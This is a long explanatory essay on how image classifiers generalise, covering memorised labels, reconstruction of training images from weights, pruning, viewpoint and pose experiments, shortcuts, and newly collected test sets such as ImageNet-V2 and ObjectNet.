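At 10 bits each, the memorised 32% of ImageNet's labels take up about 510 KB, only 0.5% of ResNet-50's weight file. But that is more than 462 KB, the size at which the Occam bound stops giving any guarantee. Some of these labels would take fewer bits, since a network may have narrowed an image's label to a few classes without training on it. Even so, the need to memorise may partly explain why the compressed ImageNet networks with valid guarantees were so inaccurate.

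Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then had scores of 0.25 or more, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorising had evidently happened in the earlier layers, which already represented an odd picture much like the others in its class.

### Redrawing pictures from the weights

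A network can memorise a photograph's label while keeping almost nothing else about the image, but Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that some networks keep much more.

Their method relies on a theorem about networks with two classes. For each training image, there is a direction in which changing the weights raises the network's score for that image fastest. If training continues long enough after every image has the right label, the weights of certain networks approach, apart from their overall scale, a weighted sum of these directions:

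θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label (+1 or −1) and ∇Φ for the direction. The coefficient λᵢ is zero unless the image is on the *margin*, meaning it is among those the network classifies least confidently. Someone with the weights but not the images can start with random noise in place of the images and adjust the noise and the coefficients until the sum matches the weights.

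Haim and colleagues tried this on two three-layer perceptrons, each trained on 500 images for a million passes. One separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, and the other separated odd from even digits. They classified 77.6% and 88.0% of new images correctly, respectively. The method recovered dozens of training images from each network, somewhat noisy but easy to match with the originals. At most three or four of the 1,000 units in the first layer had weights that looked like a training image, so the information about the images was spread across the whole network.

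The researchers ran the search 100 times with 1,000 candidate images each time, and many candidates remained noise. They identified the successes by comparing the candidates with the real training set, which an attacker wouldn't have. The result still shows that a classifier's weights can contain some of its training pictures.

This kind of recovery doesn't carry over to a large classifier, mainly because there are too few weights per image. Each weight gives one equation, and each number in each image is an unknown. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovery is impossible in general when there are fewer equations than unknowns. The animal-and-vehicle network has about 4.1 million weights for the roughly 1.5 million numbers in its 500 images, or about 8,100 weights per image. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, while ImageNet's training images contain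 193 billion numbers at the usual input size, which leaves 20 weights per image. By this count, ResNet-50 has enough equations for about 170 full images.

The count doesn't prove that a few pictures are safe. Only images on the margin enter the sum, and real photographs are so regular that someone who knows what they look like has fewer unknowns to find. But the theorem requires the network to label every training image correctly, and it excludes networks with connections that skip layers, such as ResNets. Haim and colleagues recovered images from one network that broke the theorem's conditions, so recovery may not strictly depend on them. They also found that recovery got harder as the training set grew, and they left convolutional networks for later work.

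*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes and to other losses, on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. *ImpMIA* (2025) described all such attacks as limited to simple models, mostly multilayer perceptrons, trained on at most a few thousand examples.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equations often have infinitely many solutions. Under certain conditions, merging two training images into a blend, or splitting one image into two, still gives a sum with the same weights. To test this, they added a constant to every pixel of their CIFAR training images and ran the attack without information about the range of pixel values. With a small constant, the results vaguely resembled a few training images, often as averages of several, and with a large one the attack failed entirely. However,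 an attacker knows the range for ordinary photographs, so this protects only an owner who shifts the images secretly.

The theorems that guarantee recovery of training images cover rather special networks. Shen and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their input to a fixed power. If the power is one or two, the weights determine only certain totals over all the images, and nobody can recover the individual images from those totals. If the power is three or higher and the layer is wide enough, the weights exactly determine the images on the margin. For CIFAR-sized images, the proof requires at least 4.7 million hidden units, compared with 1,000 per layer in Haim and colleagues' networks. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can approximately recover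 a whole training set from a sufficiently wide network whose first layer is random and fixed. The method uses the network's starting weights as well as the trained ones.

### What pruning forgets

If a classifier's weights hold both regularities and individual labels, compressing them further should reduce accuracy on some images more than others. Feldman expected rarer groups to lose more accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for such differences in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They either removed the smallest weights gradually during training (*gradual magnitude pruning*) or rounded the weights afterwards, and trained 30 networks for each level of pruning.

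They counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly relative to the overall accuracy. They also counted the test images for which the most frequent answer of the 30 compressed networks differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
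| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy by only four percentage points, but it changed the most common prediction for a tenth of the 50,000 test images. The losses in accuracy were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

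The smaller numbers in the table are weak evidence, because at the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, chance alone would make about 50 of 1,000 classes count as affected. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes accuracy, yet about 2,000 answers change, so the networks were probably already nearly evenly split on many of these images. The figures for heavy pruning are well above these levels.

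The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which got about 40% of them right. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected ones. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the unaffected ones, and several objects appeared in 59% and 40% respectively. "Atypical" here often means ambiguous, and a changed answer isn't always worse. In a separate dataset of celebrity portraits, the affected images disproportionately had attributes that were rare in the data, which is closer to what Feldman meant.

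Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks also did worse on ImageNet-C, which consists of test images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy, relative to the unpruned networks, by 40% under one kind of noise and by 8% under changes in brightness.

### Compressed networks that became more robust

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) reported apparently opposite results in *A Winning Hand*. They compared six pruning methods on five CIFAR-10 networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the pruned networks on corrupted copies of the test images. Four of the methods produced networks that were more robust than the unpruned originals, with similar accuracy on clean images.

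The two that didn't were gradual magnitude pruning and fine-tuning, which prunes a finished network and then briefly trains it again. Hooker and colleagues had also used gradual magnitude pruning, so the studies agree that this method makes networks more fragile. The other four come from research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can do the work of the large network around them. Two of them prune a trained network in several rounds. After each round, they reset either the remaining weights or the learning-rate schedule to an early stage and train again. These two methods gave moderate gains in both accuracy and robustness.

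The other two methods don't train the weights. They start with a large random network and use the training images only to decide which weights to keep. These methods gave the largest gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy. The resulting networks also have short descriptions, because Bob can regenerate the random weights himself. If 95% of the weights are removed, Alice can specify which ones remain in about 0.29 bits per original weight. A short description therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile.

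Diffenderfer and colleagues also suspect that the original network has to be large enough, so the pruning method may not be the whole explanation. They cite an earlier study in which pruning made a small ResNet less robust on the same kind of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They say it remains unclear why only some methods work.

The two studies also measured different things. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over corrupted versions of the whole test set, in which most images show ordinary objects. Their networks could improve on blurred photographs of common cars while getting worse on rare ones, and the averages wouldn't show it. Hooker and colleagues examined individual images and classes, but their experiments didn't include lottery-ticket methods.

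Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument therefore needs correcting. A large classifier's weights hold regularities shared by many images and the labels of many individual images, but they do not generally store the images themselves. A single training photograph of an overturned car may enable a network to recognise a very similar one. But the pairs that Feldman and Zhang found were close lookalikes, so they give little reason to expect the same photograph to help with an overturned car in snow, at night, seen from the other side.

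## Controlled experiments on pose, lighting, weather and background

A network may fail to recognise an overturned car in snow at night because of the snow, the darkness or the car's position, and a single photograph can't show which. To find out, researchers change one factor and keep the others the same. Photographs from the internet rarely allow this, so most of the experiments use computer graphics, toys on a turntable or photographs with artificial distortions.

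### Cars from sides the network has never seen

If every training picture of a Ford Thunderbird shows its front, and every picture of a Mitsubishi Lancer shows its side, will a network recognise a Thunderbird from the side? Yuille and Liu left open the same kind of question about red cars at night. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested the question about viewpoints on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*.

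The Biased-Cars dataset contains 15,000 rendered street scenes, with five car models and viewpoints running from the front of the car to its side. Dividing the viewpoints into five 18-degree bins gives 25 combinations of model and viewpoint. Colour, distance, lighting, background and occlusion also vary from image to image.

They withheld five of the 25 combinations, one for each model and each viewpoint. The training images came from some or all of the other 20, with equal numbers of combinations per model and per viewpoint, so the networks saw every model and every viewpoint in training but never the five withheld combinations. Each training set had 3,400 images in total, so a set with ten combinations had 340 images of each, and a set with all 20 had 170 of each.

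The networks had to identify both the model and the viewpoint. Training on more combinations of the two substantially raised accuracy on the withheld combinations, even though each training combination had fewer images. Accuracy on new images of the training combinations fell somewhat, because each model appeared in more varied views. Networks trained on fewer combinations would therefore have scored higher on an ordinary held-out test, despite doing worse on the withheld combinations.

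Madan and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes, and with four other network architectures. Networks trained on more combinations were also better at naming the car models from behind, although no training image showed them from that angle.

Adding combinations also brings some training viewpoints closer to the withheld ones, which might explain the improvement. To rule this out, the researchers started with the closest viewpoints and then added more and more distant ones, and accuracy still rose. In a video with the same title as the paper, Boix, Madan and colleagues (2022) said this result surprised them because varied images that didn't resemble the test images helped more than less varied images that did.

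Madan and colleagues added images of the same combinations until accuracy on the withheld combinations stopped rising, which is how they arrived at the figure of 3,400.

### Units that respond to a car from every side

Each unit in a network outputs a number, its *activity*, for every image. Madan and colleagues averaged the activity of each unit over the images of each combination and rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. They then looked for the car model to which the unit responded most strongly and calculated two scores:

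selectivity = (â − ā)/(â + ā),

invariance = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity across viewpoints).

Here â is the unit's average activity for its preferred model, and ā is its average activity for all the other models. The invariance score uses only the images of the preferred model. The *specialisation score* is the square root of the product of selectivity and invariance.

Suppose a unit averages 0.9 for the Thunderbird and 0.1 for the other cars, and its activity for the Thunderbird stays between 0.8 and 1 from every side. Its selectivity and invariance are both 0.8, and so is its specialisation. A second unit responds only to the front of a Thunderbird. Its selectivity is 1, but its invariance is 0, so its specialisation is also 0. One would expect units like the second in a "dictionary of templates", and they don't help to recognise a Thunderbird from a new side.

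As the number of training combinations grew, the median specialisation score and accuracy on the withheld combinations both rose. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, and that networks may generalise in ways that scores for single units don't capture.

A unit that responds equally to all viewpoints can't help identify the viewpoint, so the tasks of identifying the model and identifying the viewpoint compete for units. This may be why two separate networks, one for each task, did much better on the withheld combinations than one shared network with two outputs. The separate networks still did better with an eighth as many units. On the combinations seen in training, the shared network did as well or slightly better.

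A network's architecture also matters. A ResNet ends with a pooling step that combines each feature over the whole image, which makes the feature's position less important. When Madan and colleagues removed this step, accuracy at naming digits in positions withheld from training fell to the level of guessing. The training images were the same, so the drop came entirely from the change in architecture.

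The answer to Yuille and Liu's question is therefore that networks can learn to separate a car's model from its viewpoint, but how well they do it depends on their architecture and on how many combinations of model and viewpoint are in the training data.

### More images or more combinations

Two recent groups of experiments measured this more systematically. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used images with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, giving n² combinations, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. They trained ResNet-50s from random weights on five artificial datasets. They then picked the stage of training with the highest accuracy on the unseen combinations, which gave the networks an unusual advantage.

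When each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in two combinations during training, the networks labelled familiar combinations almost perfectly but often failed on new ones. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing. This is probably because each colour had appeared with only two of the three digits, so a network that learned to use colour to rule out the third digit would get the new combinations wrong.

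Uselis and colleagues made the training sets up to four times larger to see whether more images would help. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each value appeared in only one combination. If all the 3s are red and all the other digits have other colours, no learner could tell from the images whether "red" refers to the colour or to the digit, however many it saw. The plateau at 3,400 images in Madan and colleagues' work is better evidence that quantity alone isn't enough.

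Increasing the share of combinations in the training set had a large effect:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations | What the network's representation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About the level of guessing | Neither property reliably |
| 25–75% | 60–80% | Both properties, partly mixed |
| 75–100% | Above 90% on most datasets | Both properties, nearly additive |

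"Additive" means that the list of numbers by which the network represents a red square is approximately one list for "red" plus another for "square". If this holds exactly, a new combination follows from familiar ones:

blue circle = red circle + blue square − red square.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is perfectly additive and the values are independent enough of each other, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. The learner in the car grid, with one number per level, was additive in this way, but here ordinary training produced something close to it when the data were varied enough.

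A follow-up by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argues that the additive structure is also necessary under standard training. They found it partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of networks pretrained on large image collections. Networks with more additive representations tended to do better on unseen combinations. In the 2025 experiments, pretrained networks beat the ResNet-50s trained from scratch, but none was perfect, and all improved with more varied examples.

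These experiments don't show whether a network needs a fixed share of all combinations or just a certain number per value, because the two rose together in the main comparisons. If the high percentages in the table applied to every grid, large grids would need impractically many images. Nobody can photograph 75% of 35 billion kinds of car picture. Even LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as a "tiny seat". The theorem suggests that the number per value matters, rather than the share, once the representation is additive, but getting an additive representation may take much more.

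In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images instead of classifying them, to draw simple shapes of a given colour, size or position. Models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better on new combinations than models trained on few combinations with many images of each.

They also tested values between and beyond the training values. The models were always right on the values they had trained on.

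| Property | Range in training | Correct between training values | Correct beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | A central square | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | – | 52.5% |

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference beyond the training range. The percentages don't carry over to classifiers, because drawing a circle is a different task from recognising one. But they fit Yuille and Liu's looser claim that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, with distance measured along a specified property.

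The average for rotation hides wide variation between runs. Sethi and colleagues trained the same model ten times, with the same procedure and range of training angles but different random starting points. Every run was perfect on the training angles. On unseen angles, four runs drew the arrow correctly almost every time, with average errors below 2°, while three were off by more than 30°. So what a training set "implies" about unseen cases, in the wording of premise 2, can depend on chance.

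### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rotated and moved 3D models of familiar objects and showed the renderings to networks trained on ImageNet. The networks misclassified 97% of the poses, even though they recognised the objects in their usual positions. For instance, they labelled a school bus on its side as a snowplough or a punching bag.

Abbas and Deny compared 37 later networks in 2023. The best openly available one, a version of EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images, got 14.5% of random poses wrong. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the objects and the ranges of poses differed, but the improvement is clearly large.

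These figures don't measure how hard the poses are for people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed the same 147 renderings of 51 kinds of object to 24 people and various networks. Each person or network chose between two names for every image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Five networks designed only for vision made a single mistake among them on upright objects. On rotated objects, the best of the five scored 70.1%, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to networks, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had failed on. On the other rotated images, the best of the five scored 82%, and people still scored close to 100%.

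People lost most of this advantage when they had less time. Ollikka and colleagues showed each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds and then covered it with flickering noise. Accuracy on rotated objects fell close to the networks' level, while accuracy on upright ones fell much less. People seem to need extra processing to recognise an object in an odd pose. Even with limited time, people and the networks made mistakes on different images, so the networks aren't simply equivalent to people who had only a brief look.

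Among the large models trained on both images and text, the accuracy of GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP also dropped sharply on rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, nearly as high as people. These models are now old, but Gemini's result showed that trained networks can handle such poses. Its training data aren't public, so we can't tell from this result whether it generalised to these poses or had seen many similar views. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) still warns that leading vision networks can fail catastrophically from unusual viewing angles.

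### Objects partly out of sight

Yuille's group continued the work on occlusion that began with Wang and colleagues' voting model. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He and colleagues kept the early layers of an ordinary network and replaced its final layers with a model of how an object's parts fit together. This model can attribute any region of the image to an unknown object in front, so a lamp post that hides a headlight doesn't count as evidence against a car.

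The combined network classified partly hidden objects much better than ordinary networks, even without any occluded objects in its training set. Ordinary networks remained unreliable even after training on many images with artificial occlusion. So if a network's structure accounts for occlusion, its training data needn't include all 550 billion ways to hide the parts of a car.

### Artificial fog, snow, blur and noise

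ImageNet-C, which Hooker and colleagues used to test their pruned networks, is the standard test of how well classifiers handle degraded images. Hendrycks and Dietterich published it in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and weather effects, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five strengths each. Since the photographs stay the same, any loss of accuracy is due to the distortion.

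An ordinary ResNet-50 of that time classified about 76% of the original images correctly, but only about 39% of the distorted versions on average. People can still recognise most of the distorted images, so the distortions don't simply remove the information needed to classify them.

Training on distorted images helps, but often only for the same distortion. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of distortion could beat people on that type and still do very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't prepare them for another kind of noise that people see as quite similar. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the distortions in ImageNet-C before testing them on it.

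The artificial weather in ImageNet-C is crude. Its fog is a cloudy random pattern laid over the photograph, and unlike real fog, it doesn't get thicker with distance. The closest things to a lighting test are changes in brightness and contrast, which affect the whole picture evenly, while a low sun or a pair of headlights creates shadows and glare in particular places. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore encouraging evidence that a classifier can handle blurred or noisy images, but weaker evidence that it can handle driving in fog or at night.

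### Short rules that fail elsewhere

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training set for a reason that doesn't hold more generally, like "water means fish". Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a well-known example in 2018, in which image-recognition software easily found cows on green pastures but often missed them on a beach. They also trained networks on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The networks made many more mistakes on the same species at new camera locations than at familiar ones. A new location also differs in its lighting, camera angle and distance from the animals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

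In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues separated texture from shape by altering pictures to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly classified the cat as an elephant, while people mostly said it was a cat. Many researchers concluded that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture.

That conclusion now looks too strong. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains, the test shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict, but not how much it depends on each in ordinary pictures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured the effect. They found that CNNs rely mostly on local shape (the outlines of small pieces of an object), and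 that newer architectures and training methods reduce this dependence considerably.

The preference for simple rules is easiest to see in data designed to test for it. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digit. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles made no difference.

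They found the same with lists of numbers in which any one of several features determined the label. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simplest feature separated the classes, while on each of the others the classes alternated across five bands. They measured the probability that a network would score a random example from one class above a random example from the other. This probability was 0.5 with the simplest feature randomised and 1.0 with all the complex ones randomised. Increasing the number of complex features didn't change these results.

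It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that there is no general definition of a "feature", which is why the demonstrations rely on partly artificial data. The preference for simple features can also do harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can reduce accuracy on a group of images that is more complex for the network, even when every group has the same number of examples.

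The digits and vehicles are a harder case for the compression argument than fog. An ideal compressor may leave out a rule for fog because few images need it, but here it leaves out a rule that is correct for every image. Once Alice has sent Bob the short rule about digits, he can work out all the labels, so a rule about cars and trucks would only make the message longer. The Occam bound even gives a better guarantee for the digit rule than for the vehicle rule. That guarantee holds for new images from the same source, but if someone pairs digits and vehicles at random, the digit rule is wrong half the time.

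Counterexamples can change which rule is shorter overall. Suppose that in 1% of a million training images the digit and the vehicle disagree, and that the label always follows the vehicle. Alice now has to tell Bob where the digit rule fails, which takes

1,000,000 × (0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99)) ≈ 81,000 bits.

The vehicle rule is then worth sending if it is at most 81,000 bits, or about 10 KB, longer than the digit rule. If the two rules never disagree, it's never worth sending, however many images there are. This is probably part of why variety helped more than quantity in the experiments with withheld combinations. Every new pairing of a car model with a viewpoint is a counterexample to some rule that confuses the two.

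### What renderings leave out

Renderings let researchers identify exactly what caused a failure, but the images contain only what somebody chose to include. Ollikka and colleagues, for example, showed their objects without any background. This made rotation the only difference between the upright and rotated images, but it also removed the surroundings that might help a person or a network recognise an overturned car on a road. Biased-Cars has realistic streets, but Madan and colleagues tested only rigid objects. They mention that people and animals, whose parts move, would be more complicated.

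Rendered surfaces also differ from photographed ones in ways that can affect a network's performance. *PoseGAM* (2025) describes a system, trained on synthetic images, that estimates an object's position and orientation. Its developers also tried another network on the same task and attributed its poor results partly to differences in appearance between computer models and real photographs. Their own system improved most on a set of photographs with single, mostly unobstructed objects, which they attribute to the photographs' similarity to their synthetic training images.

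We can't use a network's failure rate on renderings as its failure rate on the road. If it gets 14.5% of random poses wrong, we learn little about how many real cars it will miss, because almost all of them will be upright. The number of training images needed may also differ between renderings and photographs. Madan and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations levelled off at 3,400 images for the rendered cars and 70,000 for photographs of toy vehicles.

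## Newly collected test sets and what they show across many models

Researchers measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on real photographs from a new source by collecting new photographs of classes that existing networks were trained to recognize. They run many networks on these photographs without further training and compare each network's accuracy with its accuracy on the original test set. They test many networks because one network's loss could be specific to that network, whereas a pattern across hundreds shows how far progress on the original test set extends to other images.

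### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes the mildest test of this kind, which repeated as closely as possible the procedure that had produced ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out those that showed the right object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers then built the set now known as ImageNet-V2 by choosing 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals class by class.

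| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The models' accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress at the time, but their ranking hardly changed. With 10,000 images, chance explains a difference of at most about two points.

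A more worrying explanation was that developers had been using the same images to choose between networks for almost ten years. If networks had gradually become tuned to those particular images, the later ones should have improved less on the new images than on the old. Instead, the results followed

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points,

so every point gained on the original images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, where the researchers made a new test set of 2,000 images, the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues note that reuse could still have cost all models the same amount, which this comparison wouldn't reveal.

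That leaves the images themselves. The researchers built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, with stricter rules for selection frequency.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

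The researchers checked by hand that the labels in all three sets were correct. Choosing pictures that more workers recognised was enough to turn a large loss in accuracy into a small gain.

### How much of the loss came from choosing the images

They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original images, slightly below that of the matched set, so the matched images should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. They explain it with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These fair coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only half the time on the next flip.

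A selection frequency based on ten workers is noisy in the same way. Flickr search results contain many unclear pictures, so one that seven out of ten workers picked is more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. The loss of accuracy also grew from 12 to 14 points when they repeated the matching with only five workers per picture, as expected with noisier frequencies.

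They estimate that unequal selection frequencies account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, leaving 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) unexplained. The exact split depends on a statistical model of the noise. With a simpler noise correction, the new measurements leave 4.6 points unexplained, and with no correction they leave 5.7. All three figures are less than half the original loss.

ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence for the argument about missing conditions, because its images come from the same site and period as ImageNet's, and most of the drop in accuracy probably comes from a few more unclear pictures. But it does show that a figure like 76% accuracy depends on how the test photographs were chosen as much as on the network.

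### Test sets with a deliberate change

Photographs posted online tend to show a chair upright and in a suitable room. For ObjectNet, a harder test, Barbu and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers photograph everyday objects with a phone app, varying the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's classes. Leading networks of 2019 scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

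*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original test for giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes when the task was to name one object in each. A follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), reports that showing the networks only the object improved their performance by around 20–30%. Relative to Barbu and colleagues' published figures, this recovered about 10–15% of the loss, but a large drop remained. Many of the pictures were also hard for people, and people and networks tended to do well or badly on the same pictures. Because ObjectNet changes three factors together, it can't show how much of the remaining drop is due to each.

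Other test sets differ more from ImageNet's photographs. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of black-and-white drawings. Both test whether a network recognises an object without its usual colours and textures.

ImageNet-A is defined by a model's errors rather than by a condition. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled photographs and kept 7,500, in 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This selection guarantees that a ResNet-50 does terribly on the set, so its score doesn't show how common such photographs are. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested many networks on ImageNet-A. Those weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to guessing, while the scores of stronger ones rose steeply with their ImageNet accuracy.

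The WILDS collection takes its shifts from practical uses of image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used three of its datasets:

- iWildCam has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and its test images come from cameras that supplied no training images.
- FMoW has satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and a network's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.
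- Camelyon17 has tissue samples that may contain breast cancer. The test samples come from a hospital that is absent from the training set and stains and scans its samples differently.

In the fog example, good results on common images raised the average and hid bad results on rare ones. Scoring by the worst region avoids this problem.

Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes and in different countries. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tested 27 networks on 1,600 of these photographs, from four regions and from households with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841. Networks that did better overall recognized objects better in both richer and poorer homes, but they gained more percentage points in richer homes, so they did not close the income gap.

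### Accuracy on a straight line

The near-constant ranking of models on ImageNet-V2 is part of a broader pattern. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

The line is straightest after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has this share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a shift might subtract 0.5 from every network's value, for example. That would have the following effect:

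| Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Loss in percentage points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 19 | 1.4 times |
| 84% | 69% | 15 | 1.9 times |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 times |

Better networks lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on the new test sets, which supports the hopeful conclusion. But their error rates rise by a larger factor, so an excellent held-out score can be a worse guide than a mediocre one to how many mistakes a network will make on new data.

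Miller and colleagues measured how well a line fits with R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Original and shifted images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects, changed lighting and texture (estimating pose) | 0.975 | 39 |
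| Wildlife at new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife at new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

For the wildlife networks trained from scratch, "line" is a generous description.

Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple reason why such lines might appear. Suppose each network has a single skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the inverse of the probit transformation. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

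Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

The transformed accuracy is then a linear function of s on any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets lie on a line. A shift that makes every image harder by the same amount moves the line down without changing the order of the networks. Recht and colleagues don't claim this explanation is true, but if it is roughly right, the networks they tested differed mainly in general skill, and none was particularly suited to the new images.

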